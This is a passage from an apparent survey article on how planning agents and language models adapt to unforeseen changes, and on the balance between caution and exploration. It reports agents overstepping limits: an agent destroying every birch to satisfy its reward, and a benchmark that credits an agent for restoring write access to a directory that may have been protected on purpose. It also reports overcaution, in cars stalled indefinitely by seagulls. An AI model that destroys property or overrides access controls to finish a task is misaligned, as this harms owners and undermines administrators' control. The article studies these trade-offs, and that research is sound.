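| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, unguided | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires placing the tap at a new kind of tree | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | never converged |
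| Trees require an axe, and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) |
| Trees require an axe that is somewhere in the field | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) |
| The table is on fire, and the water is somewhere in the field | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) |

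Both versions of RAPid-Learn adapted far faster than the retrained network, but guidance made learning slower in the last three tests. Most of the speedup therefore seems to come from having a smaller problem to learn. The agent could also use existing operators such as "approach the tree" while it learned. When Goel and colleagues removed these operators, the unguided version never learned to deal with the fire if it had to find the water first. Guidance may therefore matter more when the missing part of the plan is longer.

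RAPid-Learn did less well in *NovelGym*, where Goel and colleagues gave it a harder version of the task. It needed between 66,000 and 264,000 steps to adapt, with success rates of 95 to 100 per cent. When the crafting table was on fire, it took 252,000 steps and a retrained network took about 127,000, although the paper's discussion states that this hybrid method adapted faster to every change.

A learned executor can use distinctions that the planner has no terms for. In the rubber test, the planner's model has no predicate for standing one block away from a tree, but the policy learned to stand there. However, the agent only had to learn how to use the new actions and objects, not discover that they existed. The environment had already added actions such as "spray" to the agent's list, and the agent's sensors could identify the new objects.

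RAPid-Learn also leaves the planning model unchanged. Even after the agent has learned to use the axe, it still plans to break a tree the old way, fails, and then runs the stored executor. The planner also cannot use the new skill for a different goal, unlike SPOTTER's planner in the third puzzle.

### Deciding when to return to the plan

SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn reward the agent once the planner finds a plan, but the plan may not work. In the rubber test, the agent learned to draw rubber but failed when it next tried to break a tree, because the new kind of tree was unbreakable, so it had to learn a second fix.

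Li and colleagues avoid this by making "call the planner" one of the learner's actions. In their example, a door stops a robot on its way to a light, and the learner can either make a low-level movement or hand control to the planner. The planner then makes a new plan, which the robot follows until it reaches the goal, gets stuck or runs out of time. The whole sequence, from calling the planner to stopping, counts as a single action, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

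The discount factor of 0.8 encourages the robot to hand over to the planner at the right moment. Suppose the door takes two movements to open and the light is ten cells further on. Opening the door and then calling the planner earns a discounted reward of 0.8² = 0.64. One wasted movement lowers this to 0.51, and calling the planner before the door is open wastes an action. Without the planner, the robot would need about a dozen actions of its own, which would reduce the reward to less than 0.1.

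In two of three simulated tasks, Li and colleagues' robot learned a good policy from about 150 attempts of up to 100 steps each. It could then reuse the policy at every door in a longer corridor. A version that couldn't call the planner also did well in training on a small grid of rooms, but in larger buildings it got stuck after the first door. Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with RAPid-Learn, and they note that rewarding the robot only at the goal could make learning much slower in complex settings.

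In *RecoveryChaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a robot arm that follows a sequence of hand-written controllers, such as "pick", "move" and "place". They first run the controllers in simulation and save the state each time a detector stops the arm, for instance because it has hit a shelf. The learner starts from these saved states. It can make small movements or hand over to any controller in the sequence, and it earns a reward if the controllers then finish the task.

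An alternative is to use normal runs to estimate which states each controller works in, and then train the arm to reach those states. The table compares success rates.

| Task | Controllers alone | Aiming for estimated states | RecoveryChaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a small loaf between bins | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51 | 56 | 83 |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38 | 43 | 57 |

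Estimates from normal runs miss useful states that those runs never visit. On the shelf task, a collision sometimes tilted the box in the gripper. RecoveryChaining learned to push the tilted box deeper into the shelf before switching to the "place" controller, which then straightened the box against the back wall. The designers had meant "place" to start outside the shelf with an upright box.

Vats and colleagues also tried the policy on a real arm without further training. It recovered in all five trials with a box, all five with a mustard bottle and four of five with a can. These are few trials, but the policy had trained only with a box.

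### Planning with untested operators

SPOTTER adds an operator only after its policy has become reliable. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) uses provisional operators earlier, to guide the learning. Whenever the description of the state changes during exploration, the agent records an operator for the change and generalizes it to other objects. After picking up an apple, for example, it may assume that it can pick up an orange. The planner combines these provisional operators into a plan for reaching the goal, and the agent earns a reward for each step it achieves. It also earns a curiosity reward when a neural network fails to predict what happens next.

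Some of the guesses will be wrong, so each operator has a cost. When the agent follows a plan, the costs of the operators in that plan fall by a factor of 1.05 if the agent's rewards improve and rise by the same factor if they don't. After fifteen periods without improvement, an operator's cost has roughly doubled, and the planner is more likely to try a different plan.

Lorang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to put a can in a bin after one of five changes, such as a locked door in front of the bin. Reinforcement learning alone never succeeded within 500,000 steps. Their method reached the highest success rate on all five changes and adapted fastest on four. An earlier system from the same group was faster with the locked door, because the newer method can't plan to unlock a door until it has seen one unlock. When the lights went out, curiosity also led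 the agent to explore more than it needed to, because its readings stayed flat until it restored the light and then much of what it observed was new.

### How learned actions go wrong

An agent that generalizes from a few cases may give an operator preconditions that are too broad. SPOTTER applies its threshold to an average across the states that match the preconditions. If 21 states match, and 20 have a value of 0.97 but the policy always fails from the last, the average is still 0.92 and the planner treats all 21 as safe. The policy is also a table of exact positions, which Sarathy and colleagues say would be useless if the door moved by one cell. The preconditions could still hold, because the planning model doesn't mention cells. The executor stops only when the operator's effects hold, so an agent that failed this way would keep moving and never finish.

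The effects can be incomplete too. Suppose an agent learns to put out the fire, and its new operator lists only one effect, that the table is no longer burning. Planners usually treat unmentioned facts as unchanged, so the planner will assume that the bucket is still full. The mistake shows up only when a later action needs the water, and the agent may then attribute the failure to that action. SPOTTER avoids such errors by marking everything outside the effects as unknown, but the planner then can't rely on facts that the policy almost certainly didn't change. RAPid-Learn's penalty catches only side effects that leave the planner without a plan.

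Sometimes the agent can't reach any state from which the old plan works. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't help if the controllers are unreliable everywhere. The agent would observe only that its reward never improves, which also happens when a solution exists but is hard to find. A time limit can end the search, but the agent still won't know whether a solution exists. RAPid-Learn's limit was 100,000 episodes, or up to 30 million steps.

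The methods also need a great deal of practice. A real robot that took one action per second would need about eight hours for the 28,500 steps of the rubber test and nearly three days for the 252,000 steps of the *NovelGym* fire test. Someone would also have to replace the trees before each new attempt. Lorang and colleagues' method still needs tens of thousands of steps, and there is also the question of whether a robot should experiment in that setting at all.

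Practising in a simulator is easier than practising on a real robot, but the simulator has to include the problem the robot will face. Vats and colleagues could train in simulation because they knew roughly what would go wrong: the arm's estimate of the box's position was typically off by a centimetre or two. A change that the designers left out of the planning model is probably missing from their simulator as well. The policy would then be trained for the wrong conditions, and the error would appear only on the real robot.

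A person can sometimes supply the missing experience instead. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2020), in *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models*, had a real robot arm fit puzzle pieces into a board. The planner alone succeeded in one of 21 trials, because small errors in position made the pieces catch on the edge of the hole. When the model failed in training, a person steered the arm through the rest of the task, and the arm learned from these demonstrations. It succeeded in seven of 21 trials after one demonstration and 19 after twenty. This requires a person on hand who can do the task, but only for the part the planner gets wrong. In a second test, the planner opened a door in all ten trials despite its crude model of the handle, so it needed no demonstrations.

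## Using language models to fill gaps in a planning model

Many of the facts that planning models leave out are common knowledge. Suppose a household robot has to serve water in a kitchen that has run out of cups but has a clean bowl. The robot's model lists only cups as things it can fill, so under the closed-world assumption the planner treats bowls as unable to hold water and finds no plan. The robot could learn by trial and error that bowls hold water, but a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, can supply the fact in seconds because people have written about bowls so often.

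Researchers use language models to fill gaps like this in four ways:

- to suggest a substitute object, such as a bowl for a cup
- to state a missing precondition or effect, for instance that a cup should be clean before the robot fills it
- to propose a new predicate, since a robot can't check for dirty cups until its model has a term for "dirty"
- to guide exploration, by naming a new action to practise or writing a reward for it

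Most of these systems use a planner, rather than the language model, to produce the plan. *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (2023) describes a system in which a language model breaks a task into steps and writes operators for any steps the planning model lacks. Using those steps directly as the plan was less accurate than giving the new operators to a formal planner.

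### From a dirty cup to a bowl

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, built an early system called COWP, which combines a planner with GPT-3. In their example, the robot finds that its only cup is dirty:

1. The planner produces a seven-step plan: find the cup, find the faucet, turn it on, grasp the cup, fill it, carry it to the dining room and put it on the table.
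2. Before each action, COWP asks the language model whether the action is suitable in the present situation. For filling a dirty cup, the answer is no.
3. COWP adds the predicate "dirty" to the planning model, records that the cup is dirty, and gives the filling operator a new precondition.
4. The planner tries again and finds no plan.
5. COWP goes through the other objects in the kitchen and asks whether the robot could fill each one with water. For the bowl, the answer is yes, so COWP extends the operator to bowls.
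6. The planner produces the same seven steps with the bowl in place of the cup.

In plainer notation than the original, the operator is now:

```
FILL c WITH WATER
  c can be:       a cup
                  a bowl                              (added)
  preconditions:  robot holds c, and c is empty
                  robot is at the faucet, which is on
                  c is not dirty                      (added)
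  effects:        c is full, and the faucet is off
```

If several objects would do, the system then asks the language model which is most suitable. A robot may not need a substitute if it has an operator for running the dishwasher, since it could wash the cup instead.

To test COWP, Ding and colleagues asked 112 people what might go wrong in twelve household tasks, such as serving water or washing a plate. They collected 1,085 usable answers, such as a glass being broken or a faucet having no water. In the simulation, the robot had a 10 per cent chance of encountering one of these situations during each action, and it had access to half of 86 household objects. Six volunteers judged the resulting plans.

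| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Situations handled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COWP | 67.8 | 36.9 |
| Language model writes the whole plan, with built-in checks | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Planner with a fixed source of facts about half the objects | 55.1 | 17.3 |
| Planner alone | 44.3 | 0 |

The last column is more informative, because in many trials nothing went wrong. An eight-step plan has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of meeting no situation, which is about how often the planner alone completed its task. COWP handled twice as many situations as the planner with the fixed source of facts. It did best at setting the table, where it handled about 70 per cent, because the usual problem was a missing object that another could replace. The robot lacked the skills to handle some situations, such as a power cut or a locked kitchen door, whatever the language model proposed.

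GPT-3 is far weaker than current language models, so these percentages are out of date. The test's design is a bigger limitation because the simulator described each problem to COWP in words, for example that the cup was dirty. This let COWP skip detection and much of characterization.

### Terms that a new goal requires

A goal can also reveal a missing term. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) gives the example of a planning model for stacking blocks that can't represent colour. A user asks for the blue block to be put on top of the red one. The paper's system, TAPAS, uses separate language-model agents to write the operators, the starting state and the goal. The goal agent finds that it can't express colour and requests a new predicate. The operator agent adds the predicate, and the starting-state agent asks the user what colour each block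 is.

TAPAS can also change operators. When a goal required that blocks rest only on larger ones, TAPAS added sizes to the model and a precondition to the stacking operator. Other goals involved a robot with a battery. Babu and colleagues tested four kinds of new goal on five problems each. The success rates were 100 per cent for colour, 90 per cent for size, and 100 and 70 per cent for the battery in two domains.

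Most of the failures in the last test came from assuming a starting battery level when the system should have asked the user for it. This error is easy to miss because the plan looks sound. Suppose each move uses 5 units of charge and the robot must finish with at least 20. A battery that starts at 100 allows 16 moves, but one that starts at 60 allows only 8. If TAPAS assumes 100 when the battery actually starts at 60, the planner will accept a 12-move plan that leaves the robot with no charge.

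In these tests, the user's request stated the new rule, including how much battery each action used. TAPAS had to represent the rule correctly, which is useful, but it didn't have to discover that moving drains the battery.

### Counting what is missing and what is wrong

Robots usually have to build their starting description from camera images, which leave a lot out. For example, a handle may look graspable but turn out not to be when the robot tries it. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects such errors. A vision-language model writes the description and a plan, a validator checks that the plan follows from the description, and the robot carries out the plan in a simulated home. When validation or execution fails, the system uses the failure to revise both the description and the plan.

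SCOPE also keeps a tally for each predicate. It counts how often execution showed that a fact with this predicate was needed but missing, how often the recorded fact was wrong, and which action usually brought the problem to light. With invented numbers, an entry might be:

```
predicate:                  graspable
missing when needed:        7 times
recorded incorrectly:       2 times
usually revealed by:        trying to pick the object up
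```

When a later plan fails in a similar way, the system retrieves the entry as a hint about which fact to add or correct and which action would test it. The system gives the hint more weight if the failure then disappears or the plan gets further before failing, and less weight otherwise.

Zhan and colleagues ran SCOPE on a stream of household tasks in three phases, each requiring an action missing from the initial model. In the simpler scenes of one simulator, VirtualHome, SCOPE completed 87.6 per cent of tasks, while NESYC, an earlier system that relies on a classical planner, completed 56.3 per cent. When nothing changed, NESYC did slightly better, completing 90.1 per cent to SCOPE's 88.2 per cent, so SCOPE's advantage seems to come from adapting to change.

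In those simpler scenes, SCOPE's description was good enough for a classical planner to find a plan in 95.8 per cent of tasks, yet it contained only 65.5 per cent of the facts that mattered to the task. In the more complex scenes of a second simulator, the figures were 89.0 and 52.3 per cent. Finding a plan is therefore weak evidence that a model is complete. Some omissions even make a plan easier to find. For example, a robot that hasn't recorded that its cup is dirty doesn't need to plan how to get a clean one.

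### Repairing operators by reading their names

Language models can also repair existing operators. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) gave damaged planning models to language models whose weights anyone can download. The planning models were twelve standard ones in PDDL, the usual language for writing them, and earlier researchers had damaged them by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. For comparison, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used the search-based method of Lin and colleagues, which looks for the smallest set of edits that makes every test plan succeed or fail as it should.

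That method's search ignores what the words mean, so when several repairs are equally small, it picks one arbitrarily. A reader who sees that an operator called OPEN DOOR lacks the effect "the door is open" can guess the repair from the name alone.

| Method | Agreement with the true repairs (F1) | Test plans with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest repair | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, shown only the damaged model | 0.87 | 82% |
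| DeepSeek V4 Pro, also shown the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

F1 combines the share of proposed edits that are right with the share of true edits that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. The two columns can differ because one missed error may lead to the wrong result for every plan that uses the faulty operator. On one of the twelve models, GLM 5.2's repairs gave the right result for only 6 per cent of the test plans.

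The language models are improving quickly. With default settings and no test plans, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. But the benchmark is public, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge that the models may have memorized the undamaged originals. The researchers also left out one planning model because its author had deliberately given it misleading names. That was reasonable for a study of how well language models use names, but the scores therefore don't measure how well the models do when the names are wrong.

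They recommend having the language model rank the candidate repairs and using a symbolic method to guarantee that the chosen one passes every test. This seems right, because the two methods fail in different ways and the test plans are already available.

### New objects for a robot arm

*Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test on novelties. The researchers placed an unexpected object in front of a simulated robot arm whose planning model had no operator for handling it. In the hardest case, the arm had to make coffee, but the coffee pod was in a closed drawer.

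Their system prompts a language model (OpenAI's o3) for one missing operator that the robot could use in the current state. It does this five times and keeps the most common answer. The system takes the operator's preconditions from what is currently true of the objects involved, and the language model supplies the effects in the order they should happen. A planner then searches for a plan that uses the new operator. If there is none, the system works out which states the robot could reach next and repeats the prompt from those states. For the drawer, this produces one operator for opening it and another for taking the pod out.

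The alternative was to let the robot explore at random until it reached a state from which it could finish the task using its old model, as SPOTTER does in its grid world. Each of the ten exploring agents had up to a million steps.

| What has changed | Language model and planner | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| A lid covers the pot | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The nut is on an extra peg | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
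| The coffee pod is in a box | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The coffee pod is in a closed drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Exploration worked only for the lid, which the arm could knock off by accident.

The robot then has to learn an executor for each new operator. The language model helps here too, by writing three candidate reward functions. For opening the drawer, one of them rewards the robot as the handle moves away from the cabinet. A separate learner practises with each function, and the system drops the worst performer at intervals. The resulting executors succeeded 89 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 58 per cent for learners rewarded only on completing a stage of the action.

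These large differences address the weakness of methods that had to find a solution by chance. But Lu and colleagues chose common objects because a language model's training data would probably include them. They also assumed that the robot could recognize a drawer as a container and sense whether it was open, and that the existing predicates were sufficient, so the novelties required only new operators.

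### What a check can confirm

A language model's proposal is only a guess about the robot's particular kitchen, so each of these systems needs a way to test it, though every kind of check misses some errors.

| Check | What it confirms | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or validator | The plan follows from the planning model | The language model proposed a colander to hold water |
| Simulator | The plan works under the simulator's rules | The bowl is cracked, and the simulator has no cracks |
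| Execution | The effects that the robot can sense appeared this time | The bowl previously held raw chicken |

A plan to serve water in a bowl that held raw chicken passes all three checks, because the plan is valid, the simulation succeeds, and the water reaches the table. Ding and colleagues needed human judges for a similar reason. GPT-3 might propose drinking water from a pan, which is possible but not what most people want, and they counted such plans as failures.

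Lu and colleagues' check is stricter than most, because an effect counts only if nothing else has changed in a way it shouldn't. A robot that opened the drawer but knocked over a mug would fail. However, the check reads the true state from the simulator, while a real robot has to rely on its sensors. Zhan and colleagues point out that a real robot also has to work out why an action failed, for instance because the object was out of reach, whereas a simulator reports the reason.

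SCOPE produced better descriptions when it used both execution and the validator than when it used either alone. With only execution, it could detect that something was wrong but not identify what. The validator could find gaps in the plan's logic, but without execution, revising the description to address them sometimes moved it further from the actual environment.

A false precondition is especially hard to catch. Suppose a language model generates a false rule that a robot can't fill a chipped cup. The planner will then avoid chipped cups, so the robot never gets the result that would refute the rule. Hwang and Won's controller lost information in the same way when it relied on a wrong repair. A rule that forbids too much may last indefinitely if another plan is available, whereas one that permits too much will usually cause a plan to fail eventually.

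### Familiar objects that behave differently

The argument that language models solve the open-world problem rests on how much they cover. No designer would write down every use of a bowl, a drawer and a bucket, but a language model can draw on all of them without practice. It can also help when the observations fit more than one explanation. When the ball from the slingshot landed short, stronger gravity and a slower launch explained the result equally well. A language model would presumably rate the slower launch as more likely, because slingshots wear out and gravity doesn't change.

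That would be a good bet in a workshop, but it would have been wrong in the Science Birds tests, where the experimenters had changed gravity. Common knowledge also helps with only some of the pogo-stick variants of Goel and colleagues. It correctly suggests using water on a burning crafting table, but nothing in ordinary commerce suggests that a trader will deal only with customers who stand exactly two cells away.

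Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, tested this by altering the rules of a survival game while keeping every world playable. In their versions, cows may attack, lava may be safe to walk on, and mining stone may yield diamonds. The score is a difficulty-adjusted average of success rates over 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions.

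| | Not told the rules | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Game with altered rules for survival and crafting | 1.3% | 9.2% |

Comparing the columns helps to separate recall from inference. In the altered game, GPT-4's stored knowledge was often wrong, and its score fell sharply. When it was given the true rules, it regained most of the lost score. It could therefore apply unfamiliar rules fairly well, though not as well as familiar ones, and its larger problem was working out what the new rules were.

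Tang and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to infer rules from its own experience. After five episodes it had found about 28 per cent of the true rules. It did best on rules about terrain and worst on those about collecting and crafting, where there are more possibilities to consider. When all three kinds of rule were altered at once, no version using GPT-4 scored above 1 per cent. Part of this may be due to poor exploration, since GPT-4 couldn't infer a rule from events that never occurred. Newer language models would probably do better, but they would still have to infer the rules of a newly invented world because they couldn't recall them.

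Such an agent can compare its expectations with the results. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict whether each action will succeed, then looks for rules that would have corrected the wrong predictions. One such rule is that making an object fails unless a table is nearby. It then keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many errors as possible. On the Mars benchmark, this raised the success rate by 16.1 to 51.6 per cent over earlier methods.

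A wrong assumption therefore does less damage if the agent acts on it and the action fails. But Zhou and colleagues compare only success and failure, because predicting the whole next observation would add noise from things like the weather. Even if the language model wrote a rule that wet wheels ruin the carpet, the rule would correct no errors as long as the cups arrived, so the pruning step would discard it.

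## Choosing between caution and exploration

Acting on a wrong assumption is a good way to correct it if the failure does no lasting harm. An agent that suspects a novelty has to choose a response before it knows whether failure would do such harm. It has five broad options. The supplier, the unfamiliar trader in the pogo-stick field, can illustrate them.

| Response | With the supplier | What favours it |
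|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Follow the old plan and ignore the newcomer | The plan still works and time is short |
| Avoid | Follow a plan that keeps away from the newcomer | Another route exists, and contact might do lasting harm |
| Stop | Stand still | Any action might do lasting harm, and waiting is safe |
| Ask | Ask the designer what suppliers do | Someone who knows can answer in time |
| Experiment | Offer a cheap item and see what happens | The agent can undo a bad result, or has no other way to finish |

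After a failed action, the choice also depends on what exactly went wrong. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, describe a robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door. They distinguish three situations:

- A sensor shows that the door never opened. The robot may try again, if the rules for that device allow it.
- The door opened but has since swung shut. Reopening it repairs a condition that the next step needs.
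- The robot has put the object in, but no reading confirms this. It should look again or stop, because a second attempt could repeat work it has already done.

In simulated household tests, agents using these rules made all three repairs the tasks required, and they never improperly repeated an action whose result they couldn't confirm. But the rules come from a contract that someone writes for each device, so they help most with failures the writer foresaw.

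### What a test is worth

Suppose a known route to the goal is worth 6 points. The agent finds a new object that would raise this to 10 points with probability 0.7, but would otherwise lose the agent 20 points and end the task. The agent could also give up 1 point to test the object first, and take the known route if the result is bad.

```
known route:                6
use the object at once:     0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20                            = 1
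perfect test:               0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1                         = 7.8
test with 10% risk of harm: 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) − 0.1 × 20 − 1      ≈ 4.9
```

The perfect test is the best choice, but the risky test is worse than taking the known route. A test that can itself cause the 20-point harm is worth running only when the chance of that harm is below about 6 per cent.

Testing can be unnecessary when a bad outcome is reversible. If a bad outcome lost the agent only 2 points and left the known route open, using the object at once would be worth 8.2 points. If something blocks the known route and giving up is worth nothing, the agent can accept a test with up to about a 19 per cent chance of harm. It can also accept more risk if it will reuse what it learns. For an agent that has to make the trip twice, the test with a 10 per cent risk is worth 12.8 points, compared with 12 for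 taking the known route both times, even if the harm would prevent the second trip.

Asking can give the agent the same information as a test without risking the harm. A reliable answer would be worth up to 2.8 points here if it arrives before the agent has to act.

### Where the probabilities would come from

When an object is new, the agent has no basis for these numbers because it has no record of how often such objects turn out well. A perfect test makes this less of a problem, since testing is the best choice whenever the chance of a good outcome is between 25 and 96 per cent. The risk of the test itself is much harder to deal with. To be 95 per cent confident that this risk is below 6 per cent, the agent would need nearly fifty harmless tests in a row, and each test could cause the harm.

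Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, capture the difficulty in a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Most guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because the world resets after each attempt. SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn practised in grid worlds that did reset, but a robot can't reset a kitchen it has flooded.

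Small risks also add up. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 steps without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the mentor can approach zero.

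The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The agent asks its mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, though possibly very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the agent's average shortfall after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)). A million steps reduce the bound to about 3 per cent of its original size when *n* is 1, but only to about 53 per cent when *n* is 10.

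The method also needs unfamiliar situations to look different from familiar ones. If a locked crafting table has the same description as an open one, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the strongest formal case for caution. Their idealized agent doesn't need a list of bad outcomes. It starts with a very large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what its actions will lead to, and a probability for each. At every step it does the following:

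1. It updates the probabilities using what it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a fraction *β* of the total probability.
3. It looks for the policy with the best worst case, meaning the highest value under whichever of those models is least favourable to it.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

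The agent has two models of the new object, one in which it is useful, with probability 0.7, and another in which it is harmful. If *β* is 0.65, the first model is enough and the agent uses the object. If *β* is 0.95, the agent has to consider both models, so it takes the known route. It also refuses the perfect test, because in the worst case the test leaves it with 5 points instead of 6. It doesn't take the test's average of 7.8 points into account. This is why the agent needs a mentor, who can show it what happens when somebody uses the object.

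The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened. Take the event of the crafting table catching fire. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the table catches fire, and from then on predicts zero reward forever. While there has been no fire, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the true one, so the evidence can't rule it out. If *β* is high enough to keep this model under consideration, any action that starts a fire has a worst case of zero. The agent will then do something else or defer to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's bound is

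chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β) / w

where *w* is the probability that the agent originally gave to the model that predicts zero reward. If *w* is one in a thousand, a *β* of 0.99999 keeps the chance below 1 per cent. A *β* of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In their example, a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

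The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The first assumption is hard to justify in an open world, where the right model may be missing. Cohen and Hutter address this by using a set of models so large that it contains practically any world a computer could simulate. That makes the assumption plausible, but nobody could run the resulting agent. They acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with very simple models, and the performance results hold only in the limit.

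The guarantee also applies to good and bad events alike. If nobody has ever put out a burning table, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to burn until the mentor shows it what to do. An event counts only if the agent's history of actions and observations determines whether it has happened, so the guarantee doesn't cover a ruined carpet if the damage leaves no trace in that history.

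### Side effects of a successful plan

Most harm that agents do is less serious than this. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives fast through a puddle and splashes people on the pavement. The plan is optimal under the car's model, which includes travel time but not splashing pedestrians. As with the ruined carpet, the harm can happen even if all the agent's predictions are correct.

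Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can avoid or observe them. Reversibility can depend on who is available to help, since a robot that marks a wall may need a person to repaint it. The robot may also detect the mark without having information about whether anybody minds. Someone has to provide that information, and answering frequent questions is a burden.

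In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, and a designer sets a "slack", which is how much worse the agent may do at its task to avoid the penalty. Suppose a car's fastest route takes 20 minutes but goes through puddles, splashing pedestrians. With a slack of 2 minutes, the car can take a dry route of 21 minutes but not one of 25, however many people it splashes. Because the task comes first, they consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent would accept a much worse route to avoid an unprecedented disaster, but it would be a poor choice for dealing with puddles, because they have plenty of precedent.

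### What caution leaves undiscovered

Too much caution can keep an agent from correcting its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to hit obstacles, so they stopped for seagulls standing on the road. The local gulls didn't move. The cars' model didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds, and engineers later added this to the system. A car that only waits can detect that the gull is still there, but not how it would react if the car moved.

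Similarly, an agent that always avoids the supplier still can't tell, after a thousand games, whether the supplier would have given it a pogo stick for free. Avoidance isn't always safe, either. Stopping may be sensible in a kitchen, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

Goel and colleagues report a case in which their agent missed a solution because it explored too little. The usual action for collecting rubber from a tree tap had stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap instead. To keep its search small, the agent tried alternatives only for actions that involve a single object. Collecting rubber involved both the tap and the tree, so the agent usually gave up. In a few games, however, it found the solution by accident. A rival chopped down the tree, the agent broke the tap to move it to another tree, and rubber appeared in its inventory. The agent then corrected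 its model.

### Two policies in practice

Goel and colleagues' agent puts its task ahead of exploration. When it notices something new before it has made a plan, it investigates for a limited time, for instance by trying to trade with the supplier. After that, it explores mainly when its plan fails. Goel and colleagues argue that an agent that looked for every novelty could find too many to manage. The early investigation can still help later. If the supplier offers a pogo stick for the usual ingredients, the agent has no immediate use for the offer, but it can accept it when crafting stops working.

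If simpler remedies fail, the agent turns to RAPid-Learn. In one test, birches were a new species of tree that yielded no rubber. The agent learned to break every birch in the field, so that its planner had to choose an oak. This satisfied RAPid-Learn's reward because a plan now worked, although an owner of the birches would have objected.

Exploration can also mislead an agent. Across 288 novelties, the basic agent completed 64.4 per cent of its tasks after the novelty appeared, and adding RAPid-Learn raised this to 66.6 per cent. With a further component that watched for unusual behaviour by other actors, the figure fell to 61.9 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent's experiments changed the field, other actors responded, and the agent mistook their responses for further novelties and explored those too. They ran each version only once, so differences this small may be partly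 chance.

Liu and colleagues start with a default response to any novelty that the agent can't describe. For a robot that greets hotel guests, the default is to do nothing or to call a member of staff. A self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar black patch on the road can ask its passenger, who may recognize the patch as tar, or watch whether the car in front drives over it without trouble. Liu and colleagues also list trial and error as a way to learn, but warn that it is very dangerous while driving.

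Each policy suits the setting its designers had in mind. In the pogo-stick tests, each new game begins with a new field, so breaking birches does little harm. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that without such resets, an agent that takes irreversible actions while exploring might destroy every remaining way to complete its task. A blocked task makes exploration more valuable but no safer, so a better rule would check whether the agent can undo an experiment before checking whether it needs one. With a truly new object, however, the agent may not know whether the experiment can be undone.

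### Faults and boundaries

The obstacles so far have been accidental, but some are deliberate. The crafting table may be locked because somebody lost the key or because its owner wants to keep the agent out, and the agent observes the same thing in both cases.

Software agents often face this ambiguity. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give the example of a directory that has become read-only, and they count an agent as having adapted if it restores write access and finishes the task. This makes sense in their tests, because they made the change for the agent to overcome. But on somebody's computer, an administrator may have protected the directory on purpose.

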